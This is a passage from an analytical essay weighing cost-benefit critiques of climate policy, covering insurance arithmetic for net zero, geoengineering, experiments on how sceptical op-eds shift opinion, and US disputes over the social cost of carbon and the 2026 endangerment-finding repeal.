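Manzi's own asteroid example shows that this kind of arithmetic is possible, and that taking the asteroid risk seriously would not be ruinously expensive. He put the chance of an impact that kills a large part of humanity at 1 in 10,000 over a century, and cited an estimate that $1 billion a year would reduce the risk by 90 per cent. If the impact would kill half of the world's 8 billion people, spending $100 billion over the century would prevent 360,000 expected deaths, at about $280,000 each. That is excellent value by the standards of American regulators,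 who value a life at around $10 million, but poor value compared with vaccines, which save a life for a little over $1,000.

*Is Climate Change Worth Tackling?*, a reply in the same magazine, The New Republic, asked why anyone should prepare for flu when the money might be needed against zombies. The joke makes a fair point, because scientists know how carbon dioxide warms the planet and have measured the rise, and a risk with a known mechanism deserves more weight than a merely imagined one. The reply also cited a study that gave a roughly 5 per cent chance of warming that would make vast regions uninhabitable, so Weitzman was not the only one investigating the worst cases.

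But the other dangers on Manzi's list were real. People understand how nuclear weapons and pandemics kill, probably better than they understand how warming would end civilization. Weitzman tried to show that climate change was still the worst of the group. He considered genetically modified crops safer because nature had already tried countless combinations of genes, and he considered large asteroids safer because astronomers know roughly how often they hit. He admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He did not work through pandemics or nuclear war, but he didn't need to, since other serious dangers don't make climate change harmless.

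### Cass's "worrying problems"

In *How to Worry About Climate Change*, Cass used the same objection to compare risks. He called climate change a "worrying problem", meaning one that is forecast rather than observed, would be irreversible once under way, and would affect almost everything. His other examples included pandemics, hostile artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, failing antibiotics and falling birth rates. Each could have a fat tail, so treating climate change as special would require showing that its tail was fatter than the others.

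Cass thought it was probably thinner, for two reasons. The first was the number of steps between cause and catastrophe. For an engineered pandemic, someone has to develop the technology and release the germ, and then containment has to fail. Warming would have to trigger feedbacks that caused crises in many societies at once, and those crises would have to overwhelm every country's ability to cope and then lead to war or a general breakdown. Each extra step lowers the probability, unless it is nearly certain to follow from the one before. If four steps each have a 30 per cent chance, for example, the whole chain has a chance of less than 1 per cent.

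His second ground was that the damage would be slow. Losing half the world's farmland over 50 years would mean replacing 1 per cent of it a year, and world farm output had tripled in the previous 50. Cass also noticed that Weitzman's most frightening temperatures would take centuries to arrive. The physics supports him on this. Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails* summarizes research on the ocean's enormous thermal inertia, which would delay the highest temperatures if the climate turns out to be extremely sensitive.

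Slowness also delays the warning, though. A pandemic moves faster than climate change, but people find out about it quickly. Weitzman pointed out that the climate's full response lags several centuries behind emissions, so by the time people learned that sensitivity was very high, they would have committed themselves to much of the warming.

Ryan Cooper, a correspondent for The Week, argued in the magazine's *The terrible risk management of climate change 'moderates'* that Cass applied two standards of evidence. In Cooper's view, Cass set aside extreme warming because nobody could attach a probability to it, but relied on a forecast that world output would reach about $500 trillion by 2100. Cooper considered the forecast shakier, because better data could in principle tell scientists what will happen to Greenland's ice, while no law of nature guarantees eighty years of economic growth. He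 also argued that people don't need an exact probability to know that a disaster is possible.

Cass answered in *Adding Economic Catastrophism to Climate Catastrophism Does Not Help* that Cooper had immediately disowned the idea of a complete halt to growth by writing "I don't think that will happen". This misses the point, because one can think an outcome unlikely and still want it in the calculation, as people do when they buy insurance. Slower growth would leave people less able to cope with warming and would lower the discount rate, so future damage would count for more, though it would also reduce emissions. Cooper was less fair in suggesting that Cass gave extreme scenarios no weight, since Cass's essay says that these problems deserve attention in proportion to the threat.

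Cass argues persuasively that nobody should rank climate change first just because its worst case is terrible. His policy conclusion is weaker. He called a social cost of carbon as inappropriate as a "social cost of computing power". But a tonne of carbon dioxide causes a roughly predictable amount of warming wherever someone emits it, and the non-catastrophic damages Nordhaus estimates are enough to justify taxing it. If other dangers are as serious and get less attention, the obvious remedy is to spend more on those, as Cass partly recommends.

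### What would a 5 per cent chance have to prevent?

Lomborg's figures for net zero make it possible to test the insurance argument. His calculator gives a cost of $255 trillion and avoided damage of $24 trillion, mostly from average outcomes. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a much worse future, and call the damage that net zero would avoid in that case X. With no aversion to risk, the policy breaks even when:

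0.95 × 24 + 0.05 × X = 255

X is then about $4,600 trillion. World output between now and 2100 has a present value of about $4,700 trillion, on growth and discounting assumptions that roughly reproduce Lomborg's cost. Net zero would have to save almost all of that output, starting immediately, and no climate disaster could do that much harm so soon. Even losing all output from 2100 onwards would add only about $1,700 trillion at this discount rate. A lower rate would greatly increase the present value of that later loss, but it would also raise the present cost of the policy.

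Aversion to risk changes the answer a lot, but only if the disaster is extreme. With η at 2, each dollar of avoided loss counts for more the less people would have had left:

| Consumption left in the bad case | Average weight of each dollar lost | Avoided damage needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all | 1 | $4,600 trillion |
| Half | 2 | $2,300 trillion |
| A tenth | 10 | $460 trillion |
| A hundredth | 100 | $46 trillion |

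If the bad case leaves people half as well off as they would have been, the loss would have to last from now until 2100 for net zero to break even, which is still not credible. If it leaves them a tenth as well off, the loss need last only from about 2085 to 2100. So the insurance argument can justify even Lomborg's expensive version of net zero, but only for someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of near-total economic collapse this century and that net zero would prevent it. The evidence on warming doesn't support a probability that high. A 3 per cent chance of 4°C is a serious risk, but few economists would expect 4°C to destroy nine-tenths of the economy.

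A cheaper policy needs much less help from the tail. These figures again assume a 5 per cent chance and no aversion to risk:

| Policy | Cost | Avoided damage in the ordinary case | Avoided damage needed in the bad case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net zero, Lomborg's middle estimate | $255 trillion | $24 trillion | $4,600 trillion |
| Net zero, his lowest-cost model | $106 trillion | $24 trillion | $1,700 trillion |
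| Half the cuts, at a quarter of the middle cost | $64 trillion | $12 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

Manzi's own example, a strict limit on carbon dioxide, is cheaper still. He objected that it would cost $14 trillion more than its expected benefits, and called that "a heck of an insurance premium". At a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the limit would pay for itself if it brought a net gain of about $270 trillion in the bad case. On the assumptions above, that is roughly 6 per cent of world output to 2100, which is a large but possible loss to prevent.

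A policy that already passes a cost-benefit test can be justified without appealing to the small risk of catastrophe. In Barrage and Nordhaus's model, the 2°C limit passes this test when compared with current policies. The risk of catastrophe is then a reason to go somewhat further, and how far depends on what each further step costs and how much risk it removes.

Wagner and Weitzman later based their case on less extreme temperatures. Econlib quotes their view that the right carbon price is one that makes people comfortable that the world will never get close to 6°C. They gave that much warming a 10 per cent chance, which now looks too high because energy modellers have abandoned the highest emissions scenarios. Lower expected emissions have weakened the case for cutting emissions as insurance against catastrophe, as well as the ordinary case for cutting them.

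### Is cooling the planet cheaper insurance?

Lomborg's alternative is to pay for research into cooling the planet artificially. His 2009 panel ranked research into one such method, brightening clouds, first among climate policies. Manzi similarly wanted governments to develop technology they could use if warming proved much worse than expected. Such research costs very little compared with rebuilding the energy system.

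Weitzman largely agreed about the research. He thought putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might be "a cheap and effective way" to reduce the risk of extreme heat quickly, and saw a "desperate need" for studies of the options. But he wanted the studies as preparation for an emergency, "even while acknowledging that geoengineering might not be appropriate as a first-line defense", and warned of side effects that nobody yet understands. Cass, who mentioned the technology as one reason to worry less, accepted that having to use it might itself be a disaster.

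Suppose research produces a cooling method with a 50% chance of working safely in the bad case. Emission cuts would then be needed to guard against catastrophe only if the method failed, so the damage they would have to avoid to justify their cost doubles, from $4,600 trillion to about $9,300 trillion for Lomborg's version of net zero. This is a strong argument for funding the research first, and it makes the most expensive emission cuts harder to defend as insurance.

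Artificial cooling doesn't make emissions cuts unnecessary, because half of the original risk remains and cooling would not remove the carbon dioxide. Someone would have to keep the cooling going for as long as the gas stayed in the air, through wars and changes of government, or the warming it had masked would return. The more carbon dioxide people emit, the more cooling they would need and the more dangerous a failure would be. A promising but untested method of cooling is a reason to make smaller cuts, but it would be unwise to increase emissions because of it.

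## Do these arguments change what the public believes and supports?

The critics have reached a very large audience, but there is little evidence that they changed many minds. Sceptical opinion articles do change their readers' views, and part of the effect can last at least a month. But the articles in the main experiments disputed climate science or defended people who dispute it, which is different from arguing that a policy costs too much.

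Researchers can count articles to measure how often people could have come across an argument. To find out whether it changed anyone's mind, they need an experiment that randomly assigns what people read.

### How widely the arguments spread

Lomborg's November 2026 country-by-country columns about net zero are a small example of how widely these arguments are published. Nilsson lists seven pieces from 10 to 17 November, in outlets as different as the New York Post, the Jakarta Post and Punch in Nigeria. Several of the headlines are nearly identical except for the country's name. Nilsson complains that larger newspapers and television carry no replies, while about twenty people read his own posts. His list is good evidence of reach, but it doesn't show how many readers finished the columns or believed them.

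Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) measured reach on a much larger scale in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians*. They compared 386 prominent "contrarians", people who publicly oppose the mainstream view of climate change, with 386 highly cited climate scientists by counting their appearances in about 100,000 English-language articles up to 2016. They then repeated the count for the 224 contrarians who had published research on the subject and the 224 most cited scientists.

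| People compared | Outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 |

Contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more articles than scientists overall, but almost all of the difference came from blogs and smaller outlets. The two groups appeared equally often in the mainstream press, and among people with research papers the scientists were 38 per cent ahead.

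The 49 per cent figure is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers chose the groups. They took the contrarians from the people profiled by a website that documents climate disinformation, the lead writers of a report meant to rival the IPCC's, and the keynote speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes climate science. Many of these people were politicians, business people or campaigners who sought publicity. They chose the scientists by citations, and half the scientists appeared in five articles or fewer. An article attacking a contrarian also counted as an appearance. Petersen and colleagues withheld the names in their ranking of the most visible contrarians, so readers can't tell from it how much coverage went to cost-benefit critics such as Lomborg.

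*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) examined 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs, most of them American. It sorted their claims into five groups: warming isn't happening, humans aren't causing it, it isn't bad, the solutions won't work, and climate scientists or campaigners can't be trusted. Trained volunteers labelled tens of thousands of paragraphs, and a computer model trained on those labels classified about 4.6 million more.

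In the early years the think tanks attacked policy about as often as they attacked scientists and campaigners. After 2008 they attacked policy more, through the end of the data in 2020. The change came when Democrats had won control of Congress and Barack Obama was promising a climate law. In the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, more than 40 per cent of the think tanks' claims were that climate policy does harm. The blogs mostly attacked the science and scientists throughout.

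The computer was poor at recognizing the claim that matters most here, that climate policies are harmful. In a test, it found only 55 per cent of the paragraphs making that claim, and about 70 per cent of those it flagged were correct. If it did equally well on the full collection, its count of such paragraphs would be about a fifth too low. That undercount wouldn't create an apparent shift towards policy arguments in 2008 unless the error rate changed around then. The researchers also recorded claims whether or not they were true, so a sound objection to a wasteful subsidy counts the same as an invented one.

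The timing suggests that think tanks were trying to influence legislation. Among 14 think tanks with data for 2003 to 2010, those that got more of their money from ten central conservative donors attacked science more and policy less. This is only a correlation in a very small group, but it doesn't fit the simple explanation that wealthy donors paid for the new emphasis on cost.

According to a summary on Skeptical Science, researchers applied an improved version of the same method to five million tweets from 2022 and found that more than half of the contrarian claims attacked people and groups involved in climate science or policy, rather than the policies themselves.

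### What sceptical articles do to their readers

*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) reports a four-round experiment from autumn 2020, with 2,898 Americans taking part in the last round. Global Plant Council's *science coverage of climate change can change minds briefly* describes the design. In the first round, participants read real press articles that reported the scientific consensus. In each of the next two, the researchers randomly assigned them to read another science article, an opinion piece sceptical of climate science, an article about partisan conflict over climate, or something unrelated. In the last round, participants only answered questions. The researchers asked whether climate change is happening and has a human cause, and whether participants favoured government action and renewable energy.

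Reading science articles made people's beliefs about climate change more accurate and raised support for government action, even among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused warming. Most of these effects had faded by the later rounds of the study. Reading a sceptical opinion piece reversed the gain in accuracy. Articles about party conflict had no measurable effect. According to GW Today's *Study* (2022), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the consensus after reading the sceptical pieces.

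The experiment is good evidence that sceptical commentary can cancel out the effect of accurate reporting. But most of that effect would have faded without the commentary, so sceptics were responsible for only part of the loss. The opinion pieces also cast doubt on the science, whereas a reader can accept the IPCC's reports in full and still agree with Lomborg about net zero.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing the charge of alarmism. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave 3,571 people either one of five libertarian opinion articles or none. The climate article was a Wall Street Journal piece by Lindzen, the atmospheric physicist whom newspapers have called a lukewarmer. He argued that natural causes also contribute to climate change and that politicians were bullying scientists who challenge "alarmist claims about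 the climate".

The researchers then asked people to describe climate change on a scale from 1, a crisis, to 7, not a problem. The average was 2.8 among people who read no article and 3.2 among those who read Lindzen's, which was still closer to calling it a crisis. Democrats, Republicans and independents shifted by similar amounts. Across the five articles, the effects fell by about half within ten days and then hardly changed up to day thirty. Two of the three authors worked for the Cato Institute, which also paid the participants. Cato had an interest in finding that opinion articles work, though it had agreed in advance that the researchers could publish any result.

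Coppock and colleagues also explained why effects of this size barely show up in national polls. They estimated that about 400,000 people read a typical opinion article in a large American newspaper, or 0.2 per cent of adults. If a tenth of them change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. At that rate, moving it by one point would take about fifty articles, each with new readers, or about a hundred if half the effect wears off. The real effect is probably smaller still, because people in an experiment read what the researcher gives them, whereas newspaper readers can skip an author they expect to disagree with.

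A columnist as persistent as Lomborg might do better than this, because people tend to believe what they have heard before. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with people who accept climate science. Seeing a claim a second time made it seem truer, and the effect was about as large for sceptical claims as for accurate ones. A hundred columns repeating the same figure could therefore have more influence than a hundred separate trials suggest, but only on people who see more than one of them.

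It is also unclear whether a column by Lomborg would raise or lower support for climate policy, because he favours some of it. *In Wall Street Journal op-ed, Bjorn Lomborg urges delay with misleading stats* (dana1981, 2013) rebutted one of his columns but granted that several of his recommendations were sensible, including better protection against hurricanes. A reader who agreed with the whole column would want more energy research and fewer subsidies, and a single scale from "crisis" to "not a problem" can't record that.

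### Do voters respond to the cost?

Benegal and Green (2022), in *Cost Sensitivity, Partisan Cues, and Support for the Green New Deal*, tested whether seeing a climate policy's cost reduces support for it. In spring 2019 they showed 2,008 American adults six climate policies, each with the party that proposed it and an objection from the other party. They randomly assigned people to see no cost or a low, medium or high one. The two right-hand columns combine all four cost groups.

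| Policy | Proposed by | Support, no cost shown | Support, high cost | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed green jobs | Democrats | 49% | 48% | 66% | 27% |
| Renewable electricity by 2050 | Democrats | 51% | 48% | 69% | 31% |
| Fund for adaptation | Democrats | 52% | 41% | 66% | 25% |
| Reforestation | Democrats | 61% | 58% | 74% | 44% |
| Carbon tax with a dividend | Republicans | 41% | 43% | 39% | 53% |
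| Clean energy research | Republicans | 48% | 47% | 39% | 59% |

The price clearly affected support only for the adaptation fund. The party proposing a policy had a far larger effect. More Republicans than Democrats supported a carbon tax when Republicans proposed it, although Republicans usually worry much less about the climate. Benegal and Green concluded that objections about cost probably don't persuade many people.

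That conclusion goes too far. Everyone who read about a Democratic policy, including those who saw no figure, also read that some Republicans called it a waste of taxpayers' money that would burden future generations with debt. The experiment therefore tested only the effect of adding a number to an argument about cost. Most people have no idea whether a large sum is a lot for a national programme, so the number may have meant little to them. The researchers also never switched the party labels, so they can't show how much of the gap in the party comparison came from the party's name and how much from the policy itself.

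To test Lomborg's argument directly, researchers would tell some people that each dollar spent on net zero avoids nine cents of damage, or that the same money would save more lives if spent on vaccination, and compare their support with that of people who weren't told. Neither Benegal and Green nor Coppock's team did this, and newer experiments often still focus on denial. For example, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tests ways of protecting people from a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused warming.

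Surveys show that many people hold views like the critics'. *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (DeSmog, 2026) reports on a 2024 survey of more than 1,500 Americans, which found widespread belief in "discourses of climate delay", arguments that accept climate change but justify putting off serious action. Common examples are that action would hurt the economy or that technology will solve the problem later. But a survey can't show whether people got these beliefs from Lomborg, a politician or their own heating bills. Benegal and Green review earlier studies that found support for climate policy fell during recessions, in the United States and elsewhere, which suggests that people can start to worry about the cost without being prompted by commentators.

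The word "delay" also implies a motive. In *Intent in climate delay discourses*, Lamb and Mattila (2025) accept that interest groups use these arguments to play down the need for action, but say that in other settings the same arguments express citizens' legitimate concerns. Someone who opposes a fuel tax because they can't afford it, for example, may not have been misinformed.

### Do warnings of catastrophe backfire?

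Climate campaigners may have helped the critics by sounding too alarming to believe. *The limits of alarm* (Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia, 2026) cites earlier research that points this way. In one American study, frightening messages lowered support for climate policy among people on the right, and other researchers found that strong appeals to fear can leave people feeling paralysed.

Their own results suggest that alarming forecasts do little to raise or lower support for climate policy. In April 2024 they showed about 3,000 people in Spain one of six graphs of future temperatures. The graphs ranged from warming that stopped at 1.5°C, with 15 per cent more extreme weather events, to warming that reached 4°C by 2100, with 200 per cent more. People then rated, from 0 to 10, whether the state should pay for measures such as renewable power plants, and whether they would accept higher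 taxes to fund them. Support was about the same whichever graph people had seen, and the left and the right reacted alike.

A year later the researchers tried again with about 4,000 people, keeping warming at 2.5°C and naming a particular danger, such as floods or heatwaves. Only wildfires and droughts made a detectable difference, but their effects were inconsistent and ran in opposite directions, which looks more like chance than a real response.

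Only 2 per cent of the Spanish participants denied that the climate is changing, so the study was poorly suited to detecting a backlash from committed sceptics. The forecasts were also abstract and mostly about 2100. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested a more personal message, giving 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, in some cases from the parent's own future child. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. Because the comparison group read the factual report, the experiment shows only that the emotional letters did not measurably increase support or donations beyond any effect of the facts.

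Sceptics don't seem to react against ordinary climate coverage. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers gave sceptics either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or an unrelated article, and analysed 935 responses. The climate articles raised belief that the problem is urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, a modest but clear change. An index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07. If the index is a simple average, the other three measures rose by only about 0.02 on average.

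Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* describes a similar result from other researchers, who compared many climate messages. Several messages shifted attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans, but none made people more likely to say they would donate.

There is little sign that alarming messages either drove people to the critics or won support for costly policies, so campaigners would probably lose very little by giving up their most frightening claims. But these trials can't detect a slower loss of trust. Someone who spent ten years reading that nearly 5°C of warming was "business as usual", and then learned that scientists had dropped that scenario, might reasonably doubt the next forecast. To test this, researchers would have to show people an exaggerated forecast, correct it later, and then see whether they believed an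 accurate one.

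## Where did these arguments reach governments?

Officials can act on an argument that never moved the public, so weak effects on opinion don't settle how much the critics influenced policy. Their contact with governments comes in three grades:

- **Invitation:** officials ask a critic for advice, or offer to pay for it.
- **Citation:** officials use a critic's work to defend a policy.
- **Cause:** the government would have decided differently without the critic.

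Governments have often invited and cited the critics. Evidence that the critics' arguments led to a decision is much rarer, and the best example is a number that the Obama administration adopted in 2010. In other cases, it helps to check whether the argument came before the decision and whether the decision matches what the critic recommended.

### Washington and Perth

On 21 March 2007 Lomborg testified to a joint hearing of two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives, on the same day as the former vice-president Al Gore. He told them that warming was real and man-made but that people exaggerated its consequences, and he recommended spending on energy research. Two years later the House passed a bill to cap emissions anyway. The bill died in the Senate, but nothing connects its failure to Lomborg's testimony. Members of Congress usually know what a witness will say before they call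 one, so an appearance is rarely evidence of influence.

Tony Abbott's government in Australia also offered Lomborg money, promising A$4 million over four years for a centre at the University of Western Australia that would apply the Copenhagen method of ranking policies. Staff and students protested after the plan became public in April 2015, and the vice-chancellor, Paul Johnson, pulled out on 8 May. The government looked for another university. Malcolm Turnbull replaced Abbott as prime minister in September, and his education minister withdrew the offer in October.

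Lomborg's supporters thought the university had given in to a campaign against an unpopular opinion. His opponents thought the government was buying academic standing for a view it already held. The dates support the opponents' view of the government's motives. Abbott had abolished Australia's carbon price in July 2014, nine months before the offer became public, so the centre could not have influenced that decision. It never opened, so it did not influence later decisions either.

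### The social cost of carbon

US agencies use the social cost of carbon to decide whether a regulation's benefits exceed its costs. In 2010 a working group set up by President Obama, who wanted to reduce emissions, estimated it by averaging three models, including Tol's FUND. For a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, FUND gave about $6 and the other two models gave about $28 and $30. The average was $21 but would have been $29 without FUND, so a critic's low damage estimates cut the official figure by more than a quarter.

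President Trump disbanded the working group by executive order on 28 March 2017. He told agencies to follow guidance from 2003, which focused on effects inside the United States and called for discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept the same three models and changed only these two settings:

| Year | Harm counted | Discount rate | Harm from a tonne emitted in 2020 |
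| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Worldwide | 3% | $42 |
| 2017 | United States only | 3% | $6 |
| 2017 | United States only | 7% | $1 |
| 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |

The figures for 2016 and 2021 are the same estimate in dollars of different years.

Counting only domestic harm cut the estimate to about a seventh, because the models put roughly that share of the damage in the United States. One argument for doing this is that Americans pay for American regulations. But American emissions do most of their harm abroad, and emissions from other countries, such as China, also harm Americans. If every country ignored the damage it does to the others, they would all emit far more than is good for them jointly.

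The higher discount rate accounted for the rest of the reduction. Damage of $100 that occurs a century from now is valued today at $5.20 with a 3 per cent rate and 12 cents with a 7 per cent rate. The 7 per cent rate is an estimate of what private investment earns before tax. It makes sense for a project that takes money from such investments and pays off within a decade or two, but much less sense for harm that lasts for centuries.

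A month before the order, Michaels had told a House committee that the models used too high a climate sensitivity, but the administration did not change that value. Ted Gayer, a Brookings Institution economist who testified alongside him, had argued for prioritizing domestic benefits, which is much closer to what the order did. Curry, Pielke and the climatologist John Christy appeared before the same committee on 29 March, the day after Trump signed the order.

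The new figures, as low as $1 a tonne, were also far below anything the cost-benefit critics had calculated. Lomborg counts benefits to the whole world, even for Ghana's emission cuts, and Tol and Anthoff recommended a tax of about $33 a tonne.

President Biden restored the global estimate in 2021. Trump withdrew it again on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required one. Leaving the harm out has the same effect on the total as pricing it at zero, so cost-benefit critics should object to this as much as anyone.

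### The Energy Department's climate report

Chris Wright, who had run a fracking company before he became energy secretary, gave the critics their most prominent invitation. In 2025 he picked five scientists to write a critical review of what greenhouse gases do to the American climate, and his department published it that July. Curry was one of them. The others were:

- Christy and Roy Spencer, who run a satellite temperature record at the University of Alabama in Huntsville.
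- Steven Koonin, a physicist who had been an under secretary at the Energy Department under Obama.
- Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph in Canada.

*A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, published by the US Department of Energy in July 2025, accepts that carbon dioxide warms the planet. It argues that warming appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that very aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good. According to the report, estimates of the social cost of carbon depend too much on their assumptions to provide much independent information, and American policy is expected to have "undetectably small direct impacts on the global climate".

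Some of this is defensible. Damage of 3 per cent of output at 3°C is a mainstream estimate, and Barrage and Nordhaus's social cost of carbon more than triples when the discount rate falls to 2 per cent. But uncertainty about the cost doesn't make it zero, and in their model a 2°C limit performs better than current policies.

The claim that the effects are undetectable is true but proves very little. On the IPCC's best estimate, avoiding a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide lowers the world's temperature by about 0.00045°C, which is too little for any thermometer to detect. At Barrage and Nordhaus's estimate of $50 of damage per tonne, the same cut avoids $50 billion of damage. It is worth making if it costs less than that, however small the temperature change.

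Climate scientists reacted angrily. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* describes a review in which 85 of them, led by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University, called the report "not scientifically credible". Dessler complained that the report had no peer review and ignored research that contradicted it. Another 114 public health researchers sent the EPA their own rebuttal.

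The most specific complaint came from Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington. The five authors had correctly cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide, but they left out her results on nutrition, which showed that wheat and rice had about 10 per cent less protein and 30 per cent less of the B vitamins when carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The omission is serious because the report presented faster crop growth as a benefit.

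Two environmental groups sued over how Wright had set up the panel. Federal law requires outside advisory committees to meet in public, open their records and include a fair balance of views. Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (Harvard EELP) lists the rulings. In September 2025 a district court in Massachusetts held that the law applied to the panel but refused an immediate injunction. In December it ordered the department to release the panel's records, and on 30 January 2026 it declared that the panel had broken the law. The court did not rule on the science.

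### Did the repeal rely on the report?

In 2009 the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding obliges the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles, and similar findings support its rules for power stations and the oil and gas industry. The EPA proposed to repeal the 2009 finding in August 2025, days after the Energy Department's report came out, and cited the report to support its claim that the science was too uncertain to justify the finding.

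The EPA signed the final repeal on 12 February 2026, two weeks after the court's judgment. Inside Climate News found a footnote saying that the agency "is not relying" on the report "for any aspect of this final action". The agency's lawyers argued instead that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. *The legal reasoning behind the endangerment rescission* (Jenks and Dewey, 2026) divides the argument into three claims: that "air pollution" means pollution with local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles make no material difference to health and welfare, and that regulating them is "costly and futile".

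Dessler thinks the EPA dropped the report because it "couldn't defend it in court". That is probably part of the explanation, but the agency also had a good reason to prefer a legal argument. A later administration could answer a scientific argument with a new finding. If the Supreme Court agrees that the EPA has no authority, later administrations will need a new law from Congress to regulate vehicle emissions under that section of the Act.

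The futility claim does resemble the critics' arguments, including the report's line about undetectable effects. In a July 2026 court filing, quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), the challengers said that the EPA had first based this claim on the report and then replaced the report with a new analysis that the public had never seen. Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls the complaint "beyond trivial", but it matters for the lawsuit because agencies are supposed to let people comment on the evidence for a rule. The complaint is weaker evidence of the critics' influence, because lawyers for George W. Bush's administration had already made similar arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, and the Supreme Court rejected them in 2007.

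The timing also suggests that the report did not cause the EPA's decision. On the day he took office, Trump told the EPA to review the finding, and the agency announced a formal reconsideration on 12 March 2025, more than four months before Wright's panel published anything. The EPA cited the report to support a decision already under way, then withdrew the citation.

The repeal also failed a cost-benefit test. EPA (2026) announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, that figure covers the period to 2055 and consists of almost $1.1 trillion from cheaper new vehicles and $200 billion from buying fewer electric cars and chargers. But the agency found in its own analysis that the repeal's costs exceed these savings. Since agencies no longer price emissions, most of those costs presumably come from things like fuel.

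### The legal position at the end of 2026

The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026 (Chemnick, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, 2026), so the federal government currently sets no greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. On 18 February, the day the repeal was officially published, 17 health and environmental groups had challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, as had 18 young people in a separate case. A coalition including 24 states followed in March (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

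The case has hardly moved. In April the court declined to schedule the main written arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions, and Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) complained in mid-August that there was still no schedule. The challengers have themselves asked for delays so that the EPA can reconsider or redo its analysis. Menton suspects the court of stalling, which could give a new Democratic administration the chance to reverse the repeal in 2029.

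On 17 September the EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants. States, cities and advocacy groups have challenged that too, but *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson 2026) found no final decision in either dispute by early December. Until a court rules, both the repeal and the 2007 judgment that greenhouse gases are air pollutants still stand.

### Nine cents and a failed summit

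Wright returned to the critics' work in November 2026, during the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, when he shared the results of Lomborg's net-zero calculator on X. He asked whether people would spend a dollar to get nine cents back, then wrote "Enough slogans" and called for the sums. EcoPortal's *Chris Wright cuestiona el costo del cero neto que impulsa la COP31* (2026) repeated the calculator's totals for Spanish-speaking readers but gave them in billions of dollars instead of trillions, making them a thousand times too small. The error did not change the ratio of nine cents to the dollar, which may be one reason that figure is so widely repeated.

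The official in charge of American energy policy clearly cited the calculator within days of its launch. The citation can't have had much effect, because Trump had ordered the country out of the Paris agreement 22 months earlier and the United States had no net-zero policy left to oppose.

The COP31 summit collapsed on 22 November after nearly 50 hours of overtime. *How COP31 became climate diplomacy’s ‘darkest moment’* (Winters and Bittle, 2026) reports that more than 90 countries, including the whole European Union, rejected the draft of the main agreement. The draft didn't mention fossil fuels and left important details of climate finance open. *200 lande kunne ikke blive enige om verdens klimafremtid* (Hansen, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia had lobbied behind the scenes.

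Lomborg called the collapse "a fantastic thing for the world" in an interview with the Danish newspaper B.T., which employs him as its climate expert (Hartung (2026), in *Lomborg jubler over klima-kollaps*). He said that 31 summits had achieved nothing and that this was perhaps a more honest result. He argued that nobody can run a negotiation in which every country must agree to something that will hurt it, and that governments should fund green energy research until everyone wants to switch. Three days later he made the same case in the Italian magazine Tempi.

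"Nothing" is too strong, because expected warming has fallen by about 0.7 to 1.0°C since before the Paris summit, although nobody can say how much of that is due to the summits. Lomborg's account also doesn't explain the collapse well, because the countries that rejected the draft wanted a stronger text. The British climate campaigner Rupert Read welcomed the failure for that reason, arguing in *COP31 Failed* (Read 2026) that no deal was better than a bad one and that willing countries should now go ahead without the Saudis and Russians. He and Lomborg agree on little except that a process needing everyone's consent doesn't work.

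### Parties, prices, lobbying and war

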